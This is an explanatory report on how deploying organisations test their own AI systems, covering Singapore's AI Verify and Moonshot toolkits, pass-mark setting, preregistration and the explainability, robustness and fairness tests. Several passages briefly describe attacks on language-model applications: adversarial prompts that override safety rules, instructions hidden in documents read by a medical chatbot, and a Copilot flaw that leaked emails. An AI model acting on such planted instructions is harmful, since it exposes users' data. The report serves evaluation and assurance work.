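# Self-run AI testing by deploying organisations and the credibility of its evidence

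## Who tests their own AI systems, and for whom

In self-run AI testing, an organisation tests an AI system that it uses, or has someone test it under the organisation's full control. The organisation may be a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants or a hospital that uses it to summarise medical records. It often works with a toolkit, which is packaged software that runs a set of tests on the system and produces a report. The organisation can keep the report for its own engineers, or show it to people who took no part in the testing and must decide how much of it to believe. Singapore's government has published such tools, with guidance and case studies, since 2022 under the name AI Verify.

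### Deployers and vendors

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, built an application that reads colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on the tissue samples. It extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends a follow-up schedule based on American clinical guidelines. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital wanted to use it at scale without a person checking every case. The application uses a version of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, which the hospital accesses through a platform developed by a Singapore government software team.

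The hospital is the deployer here, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, whether or not it built the system. Anthropic is a vendor, which means it supplies the deployer with a model or a finished product. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, while the hospital knows how its doctors write and which abbreviations they use.

People in the field often blur the line between vendors and deployers. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran a pilot that matched 17 "deployers" with 16 specialist testing firms. According to a footnote in its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), five of the 17 had built their applications for business clients to deploy. One of the five, MIND Interview, makes a tool for screening job candidates, so strictly speaking it is a vendor and the employer using the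 tool is the deployer.

Changi General Hospital first tested its summariser in-house. It scored the summaries with a ready-made metric from a popular open-source tool, but worried that the score might not match a medical expert's conclusion. For the pilot, the consulting company SoftServe retested the application on about 100 anonymised past reports, for which the hospital and its experts had prepared the correct answers. The exercise took the two organisations roughly 30 hours. They have kept the scores confidential.

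### First, second and third parties

Whether SoftServe's work counts as an outside test depends on definitions, and the standard ones come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking whether things meet requirements. In a first-party activity, the checker provides the thing being checked or is itself being checked. In a second-party activity, the checker has a user's interest in the thing. Examples are purchasers, consumer groups and regulators who enforce consumer protection law. In a third-party activity, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

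ISO/IEC classify testing by who controls it, so work by an outside consultant acting on the provider's behalf and under its control is still first-party. This makes the SoftServe test hard to classify. SoftServe was outside the organisation that had built or deployed the application, as the pilot's rules required. But it developed the method jointly with the hospital, which also supplied the reports and the answer key. The test can't be called third-party without knowing whether SoftServe or the hospital had the final say.

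A deployer's role can also change depending on who receives its test results. A bank that tests a credit model before buying it is a second party, with good reason to catch the vendor's mistakes. If the bank shows the same results a year later to its regulator, or to an applicant it has turned down, it is now the provider, which makes the test first-party, and it would like the results to look good.

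Some writers use "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) applies the term to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a company's own internal auditors. In the stricter sense, an independent test comes from a party that neither built nor uses the system and does not gain from a good result. The ISO/IEC definition of independence is slightly weaker than this because it concerns only freedom from control. A testing firm that hopes for repeat business can be free of its client's control and still gain from pleasing it.

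### Testing, audit and assurance

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, testing means determining a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. Running 100 reports through the summariser and counting the wrong polyp sizes is therefore a test. The result can be just a number, and nobody can call it good or bad until someone decides what is good enough.

An auditor gathers information about the object of the audit and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the object meets requirements set beforehand. That information may include test results, policies and records. An auditor could find the summariser accurate enough and still fault the hospital for having no plan to re-test it when the vendor updates the model.

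Assurance means using evidence to give someone else justified confidence in a claim about a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy and divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Outsiders get no assurance from an excellent test if its results stay inside the organisation, or from a report that isn't based on measurement.

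Kim and colleagues distinguish audit from assurance differently. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after deployment, and is somewhat punitive, whereas assurance also covers the process that produced the system, continues throughout its life and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for all of this. Readers therefore learn very little from the word "audited" in a company's brochure unless they know what the auditor did and against which requirements.

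In the same vocabulary, a first party's statement that its system meets the requirements is called a declaration, and the same statement from a third party is called a certification. Accreditation is a third party's formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in a defined kind of work. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

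### Finding faults and persuading others

A deployer can test its own AI system to find faults to fix and to have results to show other people. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* offers companies the chance to find gaps and to demonstrate responsible AI to their stakeholders.

Singapore Airlines was an early user of AI Verify and tried it on Joey, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources. The AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success* reports that the toolkit's technical tests did not support Joey's type of model, so the airline worked through the framework and its checklists where it could. Afterwards it built tests of the principles into several stages of its development process and improved the document that describes each model. These changes helped the airline, but the account gives no figures on whether Joey answers staff questions correctly.

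A deployer might want to persuade several different audiences. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, lists regulators, board members, senior management, business partners, auditors, customers and consumers, and notes that they need different information at different levels of detail. A hospital's board has to decide whether to switch the summariser on. The hospital's liability insurer cares about rare and expensive errors, while a patient cares about a single recommendation. The wider public won't read the report and mostly wants to know that someone competent has checked the system.

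An organisation needs stronger evidence to persuade others that its system works than to find the system's faults. One wrong polyp count establishes that the summariser can get polyp counts wrong. It hardly matters who found the error or whether the sample was fair, because the engineers can check the report themselves. A high score supports the claim that the system is good enough only if the test cases resemble the real ones, the scoring was right and nobody left out the bad runs. The engineers know whether these conditions hold, but the regulator and the patient have to rely on the word of the organisation that benefits from the score. Kim and colleagues prefer outside assessors for this reason, though they grant that outsiders may lack access to the data they need.

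Members of the public seem to see the problem without prompting from specialists. In *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the UK government, 35 people each took part in two online focus groups. They said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-motivated AI developer, and they cared as much about who did the assuring as about how it was done. The sample was small, and the finding concerns developers, so people might trust a public hospital's own testing more. Participants also admitted to trusting products because they knew the brand or because friends used them, so public trust is a poor guide to whether evidence is credible.

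It helps if the deployer makes a definite claim, such as "The summariser extracts polyp size correctly in 98 of 100 reports", rather than a vague one like "We use AI responsibly". The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration observes in *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) that evaluating whether a system performs as claimed lends itself to yes-or-no findings, and that American consumer protection law often provides clear remedies against false claims.

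### How packaged testing arose

Singapore announced the AI Verify toolkit as a pilot at Davos on 25 May 2022. IMDA and the country's Personal Data Protection Commission had developed it, and ten companies, including Google, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines, had already tried it or commented on it. The toolkit combined technical tests, which measure how a system responds to inputs, with process checks, in which the organisation uses documents to answer a checklist of questions about how it manages the system. A company could download the software and run it on its own premises without sending out its model or data.

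In *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information offered the framework and toolkit for "convenient self-assessment", but said they did not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system would be safe or free of bias. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* calls voluntary self-assessment "a start" and looks ahead to independent testers and to bodies that would certify their reports.

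More than 50 companies took an interest in Singapore's AI Verify pilot, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). The AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* reports that IBM tried the framework on a credit-risk case and suggested that the tests of robustness, explainability and fairness needed more work internationally because the science was young. Singapore released the framework and toolkit as open source on 7 June 2023 and launched the AI Verify Foundation that month to look after them.

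By then ChatGPT was half a year old, but the toolkit could test only models that sort cases into classes or predict a number. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* lists generative AI among the things the toolkit cannot test. On 31 May 2024, IMDA launched Project Moonshot, a second toolkit, for language models and the applications that companies build on them. IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024) describes it as combining benchmarks (fixed sets of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers) with red teaming (the active search for inputs that make a system fail).

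The AI Verify Foundation extended its *AI Verify Testing Framework* to generative AI on 29 May 2025, and the framework now has 106 process checks under eleven principles. In January 2026, IMDA published the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines that draw on the 2025 pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. The guidelines cover five risks, including inaccuracy and data leakage, and leave each organisation to decide what score a system must reach before it is good enough to use. IMDA is gradually adding the recommended tests to Moonshot.

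The Monetary Authority of Singapore's Veritas initiative has a toolkit for financial firms. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, open-source software that researchers use to write and run evaluations of language models. The UK government has also consulted on a questionnaire that companies would use to assess how they manage AI, including how often they review their AI policy. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes a case in which a reinsurer used Credo AI's commercial platform for a bias assessment.

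### Five questions for the reader of a result

Whatever the tool, someone who receives the result of a self-run test did not see it being done. They have five questions to ask, and the hospital's summariser shows why each one matters.

1. Did the organisation test the right thing? The hospital chose the accuracy of the extracted facts and the fit with the guidelines. Neither would reveal what a tired doctor does with a wrong recommendation.
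2. Did it measure that thing correctly? SoftServe found cases where the final recommendation was right although the application had extracted a fact wrongly. A test of recommendations alone would have counted those as clean successes.
3. Did it report everything? The AI Verify Foundation published lessons from the hospital's test and no scores. A deployer that does publish a score may have run the test several times and picked the best run.
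4. Could anyone have altered the result? Whoever runs a toolkit on their own computers also holds the file it produces. The AI Verify Foundation reserves the name "AI Verify Report" for unmodified output of its toolkit, but that rule by itself does not tell a reader whether the document in front of them obeys it.
5. Can anyone else check it? A second tester would need the application, the 100 patient reports and the experts' answers, and a hospital has good reasons not to hand those around.

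## Choosing what to test and where to set the pass mark

Before testing, a deployer has to decide which risks to test for and what score is good enough. It can get a good result by choosing easy risks or a low pass mark, and no toolkit prevents this. IMDA's Starter Kit covers both decisions in its first step.

### Five risks and two ways to narrow them

IMDA starts from the five risks that it considers most common in companies' applications of language models:

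- Hallucination and inaccuracy: the application gives wrong or invented answers, either about the world or about a source document.
- Bias in decision making: its recommendations are systematically unfair to certain groups or organisations.
- Undesirable content: it produces material that is socially harmful, illegal or against the policies that apply to its use.
- Data leakage: it reveals sensitive information.
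- Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: common attack phrasings can override its safety rules.

The list suits applications that produce text. AI agents also take actions through other software, so they can fail in further ways. IMDA launched a separate kit for them on 14 October 2026. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the kit checks the tools an agent uses, the data it accesses and the decisions it makes.

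Most organisations lack the resources to test everything, so IMDA offers two ways to choose which risks to test. A deployer can take a comprehensive risk framework, often one that maps onto regulations, and rate each risk for the intended use. Or it can start from what matters to itself and to the people affected, and consider regulations later. In the 2025 assurance pilot, the bank Standard Chartered and its tester PwC rated a full list, while Changi Airport started from what mattered for its customer chatbot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the airport's approach as often faster, but warns that a deployer may have to justify its choices afterwards.

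An outsider learns more from the full list, because it can show which risks the deployer rejected and why. The other approach may leave a record only of the risks the deployer kept, and it reflects the views of the people affected only if someone asked them. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), advises organisations to check their list of risks with legal, product, technical and compliance teams, whose members normally all work for the deployer.

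Starting from how an application will be used reveals risks that a general list describes only vaguely. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, worried that someone might prompt the system into reporting zero emissions. It also named inaccuracy and data leakage as key risks. Its list leaves out bias and undesirable content, which seems reasonable for software that reads electricity bills, but readers have to guess at the reasoning. An explanation matters because a risk left off the list isn't tested at all, which is more lenient than any pass mark.

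### Rating severity and likelihood

The deployer next judges which risks are material. According to IMDA, organisations generally call a risk material if bad output could damage their reputation or get them into legal trouble. They also consider effects on safety, life opportunities, society and national security. Reputation is a flawed measure because harms that nobody traces back to the deployer don't affect it.

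For a finer rating, IMDA lists factors that affect severity and likelihood. Severity depends on the stakes of the field, who is affected (including people who never use the application, such as a doctor's patients), whether outsiders can use it, and which other systems it connects to. Likelihood depends partly on human oversight and the volume of output. It also rises if the application accepts open-ended questions or handles complex tasks, or if someone has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples), which can erode its safeguards. The vendor's own test results are another factor.

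These factors can conflict. A hospital may rate inaccuracy as unlikely to cause harm because doctors review every summary, but doctors who face hundreds of summaries a day may start to approve them without reading them. IMDA mentions this danger but gives no weights or formula, so two honest teams could rate the same application differently.

### Does "internal facing" make a medical chatbot safe?

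IMDA illustrates the method with a medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories and gives triage advice on how urgently a patient needs care and what kind. Inaccuracy matters for both tasks because the chatbot might omit a key fact, invent a condition or suggest the wrong treatment. Bias matters for triage because the chatbot might systematically recommend less care for some groups. Data leakage and adversarial prompts "could be less of a concern, since the app is internal facing".

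This reasoning has some merit. Fewer people can attack a system that the public can't reach, and staff may legitimately see information that a public chatbot shouldn't disclose. IMDA gives the example of a bank employee who looks up clients' balances.

A hospital's receptionists and psychiatrists are all staff, but they should not see the same notes. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, its guidance on Microsoft's workplace assistant, the NHS tells British health workers to restrict personal data to those who need access. Internal applications also tend to hold more sensitive data than public ones, so a leak can be more serious even if it is less likely. In the Starter Kit, IMDA describes a manufacturer that considered data leakage a critical concern for a chatbot used only by its employees. The tester found that the chatbot's safeguards could work in English but fail in Chinese.

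Two flaws in Microsoft's Copilot show that the danger is practical. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, a coding error that came to light in January 2026 let the assistant process emails in users' sent and draft folders despite their confidential labels. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a second flaw, which attackers could use to steal emails and authentication codes through specially written links until Microsoft patched it. A medical chatbot that reads referral letters or other documents from outside the hospital has a similar weakness, because an attacker can hide instructions in a document without logging in.

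So it is fair to expect fewer attacks from the public when a chatbot is "internal facing", but that label is a poor reason to set leakage aside. A better reason would be one that someone could check, such as a restriction, tested by the hospital, that lets the chatbot open only the record of the patient the doctor is treating. IMDA partly accepts this, since it recommends a simple test on a small sample even when leakage is immaterial because the application is internal.

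### Hard gates and comparisons

IMDA leaves each organisation to set its own pass marks because a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot for customer enquiries, and an invented fact does little harm in a poem. It wants organisations to set the marks before testing, with a clear target for each risk scenario.

Some of these marks are hard gates, which IMDA reserves for severe or irreversible harm where even rare failures are unacceptable. For child sexual abuse material, terrorism or self-harm, the developer should fix and re-test the application until it has zero failures on the benchmark. A regulation may also impose a gate, such as a minimum accuracy for fraud detection. IMDA acknowledges that passing shows only that the developer has dealt with the known cases in the benchmark. Zero failures on the fifth attempt at the same prompts is also weaker evidence than zero on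 the first, because the developer may have fixed the responses to those prompts and little else.

Where there is no obvious absolute pass mark, the deployer can compare the application with something else. If it takes over work that people used to do, it should do that work at least as well as they did. For a tool that summarises colonoscopy reports, the hospital would need to find out how often staff copy down the wrong polyp size, which it may never have measured.

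A deployer could also set the pass mark at the level its competitors reach, but most public leaderboards rank models rather than applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how, in the pilot, the testing firm Prism Eval compared Changi Airport's chatbot with the bare language models on the firm's own leaderboard. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* ranks models by how often they refuse or safely redirect harmful prompts written for Singapore. A rate of 88% puts a model in the top third and 84% puts it at the edge of the bottom third, so a deployer with a score of 85% could truthfully call it average or close to the bottom third.

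Comparing an application with its base model checks whether the builders have made the model less safe. Goh and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on harmless data, or adding a document search, weakened a model's safety. Builders can also compare the application with an earlier version. These comparisons can detect deterioration but don't show whether the starting point was good enough.

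If no other reference is available, IMDA suggests running a small sample of the test and basing the pass mark on the result. This is the easiest kind of pass mark to manipulate, because a team that sees 82% on the sample will be tempted to choose 80%. Goh and colleagues also recommend using first results as a baseline, mainly to guide improvement, which makes sense for engineers. But an outsider learns only that the application did about as well as it had before.

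### Litmus and the 95% mark

Litmus, a service from Singapore's GovTech, lets government agencies test applications built on language models. It offers 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate answers in categories such as security, specialised advice, undesirable content and politics. The default pass mark is 95% safe answers, which an agency can adjust. In May 2025 the product page, GovTech's *Litmus*, still carried the label "proof of concept".

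IMDA defends the 95% pass mark as a realistic balance, because most users mean no harm, a few will try moderately clever attacks, and no application can withstand every creative attack. This explains why the mark is below 100%, but not why IMDA chose 95% rather than 90% or 98%.

A pass mark of 95% on 1,600 prompts allows 80 unsafe answers. If 100 of the prompts asked for medical advice and all 80 unsafe answers were among them, the chatbot would pass overall while giving unsafe answers to four in five medical questions. IMDA therefore also requires investigation and mitigation after even a single failure in a high-stakes case, such as harmful specialised advice or an answer that could mislead citizens, whatever the total score. This rule probably protects people more than the 95% pass mark does, provided the agency decides which cases are high-stakes before it sees the failures.

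Goh and colleagues at GovTech tried the approach on two chatbots meant for the public, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones made by applying attack templates to the basic set. They warn that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and that an application with a poor score may still be fit for use if, for instance, users have to log in. The score also doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every prompt would get 100%.

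### Changing the mark after the test

IMDA wants deployers to set pass marks in advance, partly to prevent "moving goalposts", but it lets them change the marks once the results are in. If an application passes with 99% accuracy but the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous, the mark may need tightening. If the failures do little harm, or another safeguard deals with them, the deployer may relax the mark. In both cases, the deployer must have evidence for the change and document it.

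A team often can't judge how bad an error is until it has seen one, but by then it also knows which pass mark would turn a fail into a pass. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a proposal for systems that must pass ethical checks before use, says the right threshold depends on context but warns that adjusting it after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias.

A hypothetical hospital plans to use a summariser's follow-up recommendations without anyone checking them. It decides that no more than 3 in 100 recommendations reaching patients may be wrong, so it sets the pass mark at 97%. The summariser gets 188 of 200 past reports right (94%) and fails.

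Suppose the hospital now says that the remaining errors are minor and that 93%, a mark just below the score, is acceptable for this kind of tool. The change looks convenient, because nobody has sorted the 12 errors by severity and the hospital could have known before the test if 93% was acceptable.

Suppose instead that the hospital has nurses check every recommendation. In a trial, it mixes 50 wrong recommendations in with correct ones, and the nurses catch 40, so one error in five gets through. With the summariser wrong 6% of the time, about 1.2% of the recommendations that reach patients would be wrong, which is within the original limit of 3%. The hospital could even lower the summariser's own pass mark to 85%, because a fifth of a 15% error rate is 3%.

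The justified change is much larger than the other, but it is more credible because the hospital kept its limit on harm and derived the new pass mark from a measurement that others can dispute. They might well dispute it, since nurses may be less alert after a thousand summaries than they were in a trial. The hospital can also no longer claim that the summariser works without a person checking it.

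Tightening deserves some suspicion as well. A deployer that raises its mark from 90% to 95% after scoring 97% loses nothing and looks strict.

### What a dated record would add

If a deployer lowers its pass mark from 97% to 93%, a score of 94% looks like an ordinary pass unless readers can see the old mark. IMDA requires documentation but doesn't specify who gets to see it. A dated record made before the test and stored where the deployer can't alter it would show the original mark. Scientists call this preregistration, and some AI researchers now do it.

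*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how much such a record can contain. Before collecting any results that would count, the researchers put their predictions, the criteria for passing each stage, the exact prompts and the scoring scripts into one file. They keep it in a version-control system, which logs every edit, and leave the original file unchanged even if they find a flaw in a criterion. A deployer using this method would need to store a copy outside its own control, because whoever controls such a log can usually rewrite it.

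A record of this kind can still be amended. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, registered an evaluation with a public registry shortly after midnight on 1 October 2026 and amended it that afternoon to apply the same four criteria to a different version of the model. Li made the amendment before that version had produced any test results, and disclosed in it that three design choices drew on the earlier version's results, so a reader can see what Li knew at the time.

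A date proves that the record is older than the report, but the deployer could still have run the test in private first and chosen a mark it knew it could reach. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses this by registering tests for models that vendors have not yet released. On 25 March 2026 its researchers fixed their datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds for such models, and later tested six of them. A deployer could likewise register its tests and marks before the vendor's next update, or before next month's patient reports exist.

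*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. A hospital or bank that doesn't want to publish its test plan could similarly lodge its pass marks with a regulator or an insurer before testing.

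### Local marks or common ones

The argument for letting each deployer choose what to test is that risk depends on use. Goh and colleagues write that a maker of aerospace parts has to worry about wrong technical answers and hardly at all about hateful ones, while the maker of a companion chatbot has the opposite priorities. IMDA does not recommend any public benchmark for bias or data leakage, because fairness and sensitivity mean different things in different applications.

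This argument is much weaker for similar uses. Two hospitals that summarise the same kind of report for the same purpose have little reason to tolerate different error rates. If one sets its pass mark at 97% and the other at 90%, a patient can't tell whether the second has better safeguards or lower standards. A common mark would make the two comparable, and the organisation that gains from a pass would no longer set the mark. IMDA itself wants results and thresholds to become comparable across applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, a programme that pairs deployers with specialist testers, is meant to contribute to "eventual" technical standards.

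Common pass marks would not achieve much without common procedures. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for AI models. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. With gaps like that, an application could pass a 95% mark with one tester and fail it with another.

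The best arrangement is probably close to Litmus, with shared prompts, a shared default pass mark and room to depart from it. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for British public bodies, has some of the same features, including a minimum baseline of testing that departments can adapt. Teams are to write down their target values at the planning stage. For outsiders to trust such a system, an agency that lowered its mark from 95% to 90% would have to disclose the change, its date and the reason to someone able to object.

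## Testing a predictive model with a packaged toolkit

A packaged toolkit gives different testers a common procedure. The AI Verify toolkit does this for predictive models, such as one a bank might use to predict whether a loan applicant will default. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* lists three kinds of technical test for such models. Explainability tests examine which facts drive the predictions, robustness tests check whether the model stays accurate when the data are disturbed, and fairness tests check whether errors fall evenly on different groups.

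The Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) gives a full example in which a fictional ABC Company tests a mock credit model. The model isn't used for lending, so its performance doesn't matter, but the report is worth reading closely because it shows companies what charts, definitions and advice to expect.

### The files that go in

The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that a tester first designs the report by picking a template or laying out pages of charts. This choice determines which tests the toolkit runs. The Foundation then asks for the model, a set of test cases, the true outcomes of those cases and a background dataset that represents the wider population. One dataset can supply the cases, outcomes and background data if it meets the requirements. The toolkit runs the model on the test cases and tests only its predictions, but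 it still needs the model as a file, which rules out models that a vendor keeps on its own servers.

The true outcomes deserve the most suspicion. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. Testing the model only on past borrowers leaves out everyone the bank's earlier methods rejected, including the people most likely to have suffered from an unfair rule. The toolkit can't detect this omission because it takes the outcomes as given.

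### Shapley values

The explainability test uses SHAP, a method that shows how much each fact about an applicant, called a feature, contributes to the model's prediction. SHAP is based on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to work out each player's contribution to a joint result.

Suppose a model uses only income and loan amount. It predicts a 20% risk of default for the average applicant and 40% for one particular applicant. Given only her income, it would predict 30%, and given only her loan amount, 26%. Income adds 10 points if it is included first (from 20% to 30%) and 14 points if it is included second (from 26% to 40%). Income's Shapley value is the average of these, 12 points. The same method gives loan amount 8 points, and the two values add up to the 20-point difference between her predicted risk and the average applicant's.

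With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the prediction when the model is given only those features. The fraction is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Eight features can come in 40,320 orders, so software often estimates the values instead of working through every combination. It simulates a missing feature by filling in values from the background dataset.

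The toolkit then averages each feature's absolute Shapley values over all test cases. In the sample report, loan amount ranks first, followed by income, age, gender and race. Home ownership, prior count and loan interest rank last. If a real credit model relied more on gender and race than on home ownership, its owner would have to explain why.

The text under the chart doesn't mention this. It tells the company that the eight features contribute 100% of the predictions, which is inevitable because the model has only eight. It suggests sharing the factors with stakeholders or, if that would reveal confidential information, grouping them into generic, non-sensitive categories. A company that followed this advice could group gender and race under "personal details". Because the chart leaves out the signs, readers can't tell whether the model favours men or women.

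Kaye and Dixon (2023) collect several objections to SHAP in *Risky Analysis*, a review of AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. SHAP can mislead when it approximates a complicated model with a simpler one. Its results also depend on which features the analyst counts as separate players. In one survey they cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the values meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular.

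The objection about complicated models hardly applies here, because the sample model is a logistic regression, a simple type whose weights anyone with the file can read directly. The survey is more worrying, because if data scientists misread these charts, board members and customers are unlikely to do better.

### An applicant of gender 233,600

To test robustness, the toolkit makes a disturbed copy of the test data and compares the model's accuracy on both versions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* describes the method, a boundary attack. The software adds a lot of noise to a case until the model gets it wrong, then reduces the noise for as long as the model stays wrong. It uses "salt-and-pepper" noise, which in a photograph turns random pixels white or black.

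In the sample report, accuracy falls from 50% on the original data to 26% on the disturbed data. The accompanying text says the model may not be robust and suggests adding noise to its training data. It does not comment on the 50%, which is what a company would get by tossing a coin for each applicant. It compares the two scores only with each other, so a model that scored 50% on both would look robust.

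The drop means little, as the report's own example shows. The original applicant is 86 years old, with an income of 64,570, gender code 1 and race code 2. After the disturbance, the applicant is 0 years old, with an income of about 154,521, a gender code of about 233,600 and a race code of about 37,768. The method treats the gender and race codes as quantities, like the brightness of a pixel. The Foundation warns that it developed the method for images and has not tested it well on tabular data. Credit records are tabular, and the version of AI Verify's *aiverify-robustness-toolbox* available in April 2026 still uses the same attack and accepts tabular data.

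Other parts of the result are also hard to interpret. The report gives a "successful perturbed rate" of 100%, but accuracy under attack was 26%. If the attack had changed every prediction, accuracy would have stayed at 50%, because with only two possible answers each change makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If it had made every answer wrong, accuracy would have fallen to zero. "Successful" probably means only that the software produced a disturbed copy of each of the 2,500 cases. The report also doesn't give the amount of noise, which matters because a model that fails after a tiny change is much more fragile than one that fails only when the input has become nonsense. The annex lists the scores of 50% and 26%, but the next sentence states that performance on both datasets is the same.

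A bank would learn more by testing its model with mistakes that occur in real loan applications, such as a missing digit in the income or a blank for home ownership. It could then report how many decisions changed for each kind of mistake. An outsider can learn almost nothing from the 26% in the sample report about how a credit model would perform on bad data.

### Comparing errors between groups

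The fairness test compares how often the model is wrong about different groups. The tester chooses the sensitive features, which are characteristics such as gender or race on which the model should not discriminate. For each feature, the toolkit calculates every group's error rate and reports the gap between the highest and the lowest, which should be close to zero. ABC Company chose only gender, although its model also uses race.

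The company also selected two measures, false discovery rate and negative predictive value. For a model that flags likely defaulters, the false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who would have repaid. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do repay. Both measure how often a given prediction is right or wrong.

A hypothetical model assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 400 people default, and the model flags 400 people, 300 of whom default. In group B, 200 people default, and the model flags 200 people, 150 of whom default.

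| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | good payers flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 100/400 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% |
| False negative rate | defaulters cleared ÷ all defaulters | 100/400 = 25% | 50/200 = 25% |
| False positive rate | good payers flagged ÷ all good payers | 100/600 = 16.7% | 50/800 = 6.25% |
| Negative predictive value | good payers cleared ÷ everyone cleared | 500/600 = 83.3% | 750/800 = 93.75% |

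The model is fair by false discovery rate, because a quarter of its flags are wrong in each group. But good payers in group A are more than two and a half times as likely as good payers in group B to be flagged.

The different default rates cause this. The model flags three quarters of the defaulters in each group, 300 people in A and 150 in B. It also flags one good payer for every three defaulters, so it wrongly flags 100 people in A and 50 in B. Group A's errors are also spread over fewer good payers, 600 against 800 in B.

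If p is a group's default rate, the same reasoning gives:

false positive rate = [ p / (1 − p) ] × [ FDR / (1 − FDR) ] × (1 − FNR)

FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate. Both are 25% in both groups, so the last two factors multiply to 1/4. The first factor is 2/3 in A and 1/4 in B, which makes the false positive rates 1/6 and 1/16. If the default rates differ, a model can equalise all three error rates only if it never flags a good payer. To lower A's false positive rate to B's 6.25% with a quarter of its flags still wrong, the model could flag only 150 people in A, and it would catch about 112 defaulters instead of 300.

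The default rates may themselves result from unfair treatment. If the bank charged group A higher interest in the past, more of that group's members will have fallen behind on their payments.

ABC Company's other measure, negative predictive value, would show a gap between A and B, but it could lead a bank to the wrong remedy. Of the people the model clears, a smaller share repay in A than in B, so the model appears too lenient towards A. If the bank responded by refusing more people in A, it would almost certainly refuse more of A's good payers, who already fare worse than B's.

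Meding and Hagendorff's *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a well-known American dispute that arose from the same conflict. The company Northpointe sold COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. These claims could both be true because the groups had different overall rates of reoffending, and calculation alone can't determine which kind of fairness a court or a bank owes people.

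### Three questions that pick the measure

The toolkit helps users choose among about ten fairness measures with three questions, which the AI Verify Foundation calls a fairness decision tree. The user first states whether fairness in this case is about equal representation, wrong predictions or correct predictions. Next, the user chooses whose treatment matters most, for example qualified people who miss an opportunity. Finally, the user states whether the final decision depends heavily on the model, which determines whether the measure starts from the model's predictions or from what actually happened.

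In the Foundation's example, an employer cares most about offering jobs to qualified candidates, and a person makes the final decision. The tree recommends comparing each group's true positive rate, which is the share of its actually qualified candidates that the model selects.

A "yes" to the third question would apparently lead to a measure that starts from the predictions. A bank worried about wrongly refusing good payers would then use the false discovery rate, on which groups A and B look equal, instead of the false positive rate, which shows a difference between them. It is hard to see why the bank's reliance on the model should determine which measure it uses. A good payer wants to know her chance of being wrongly refused, which is what the false positive rate measures, especially when nobody reviews the model's decisions.

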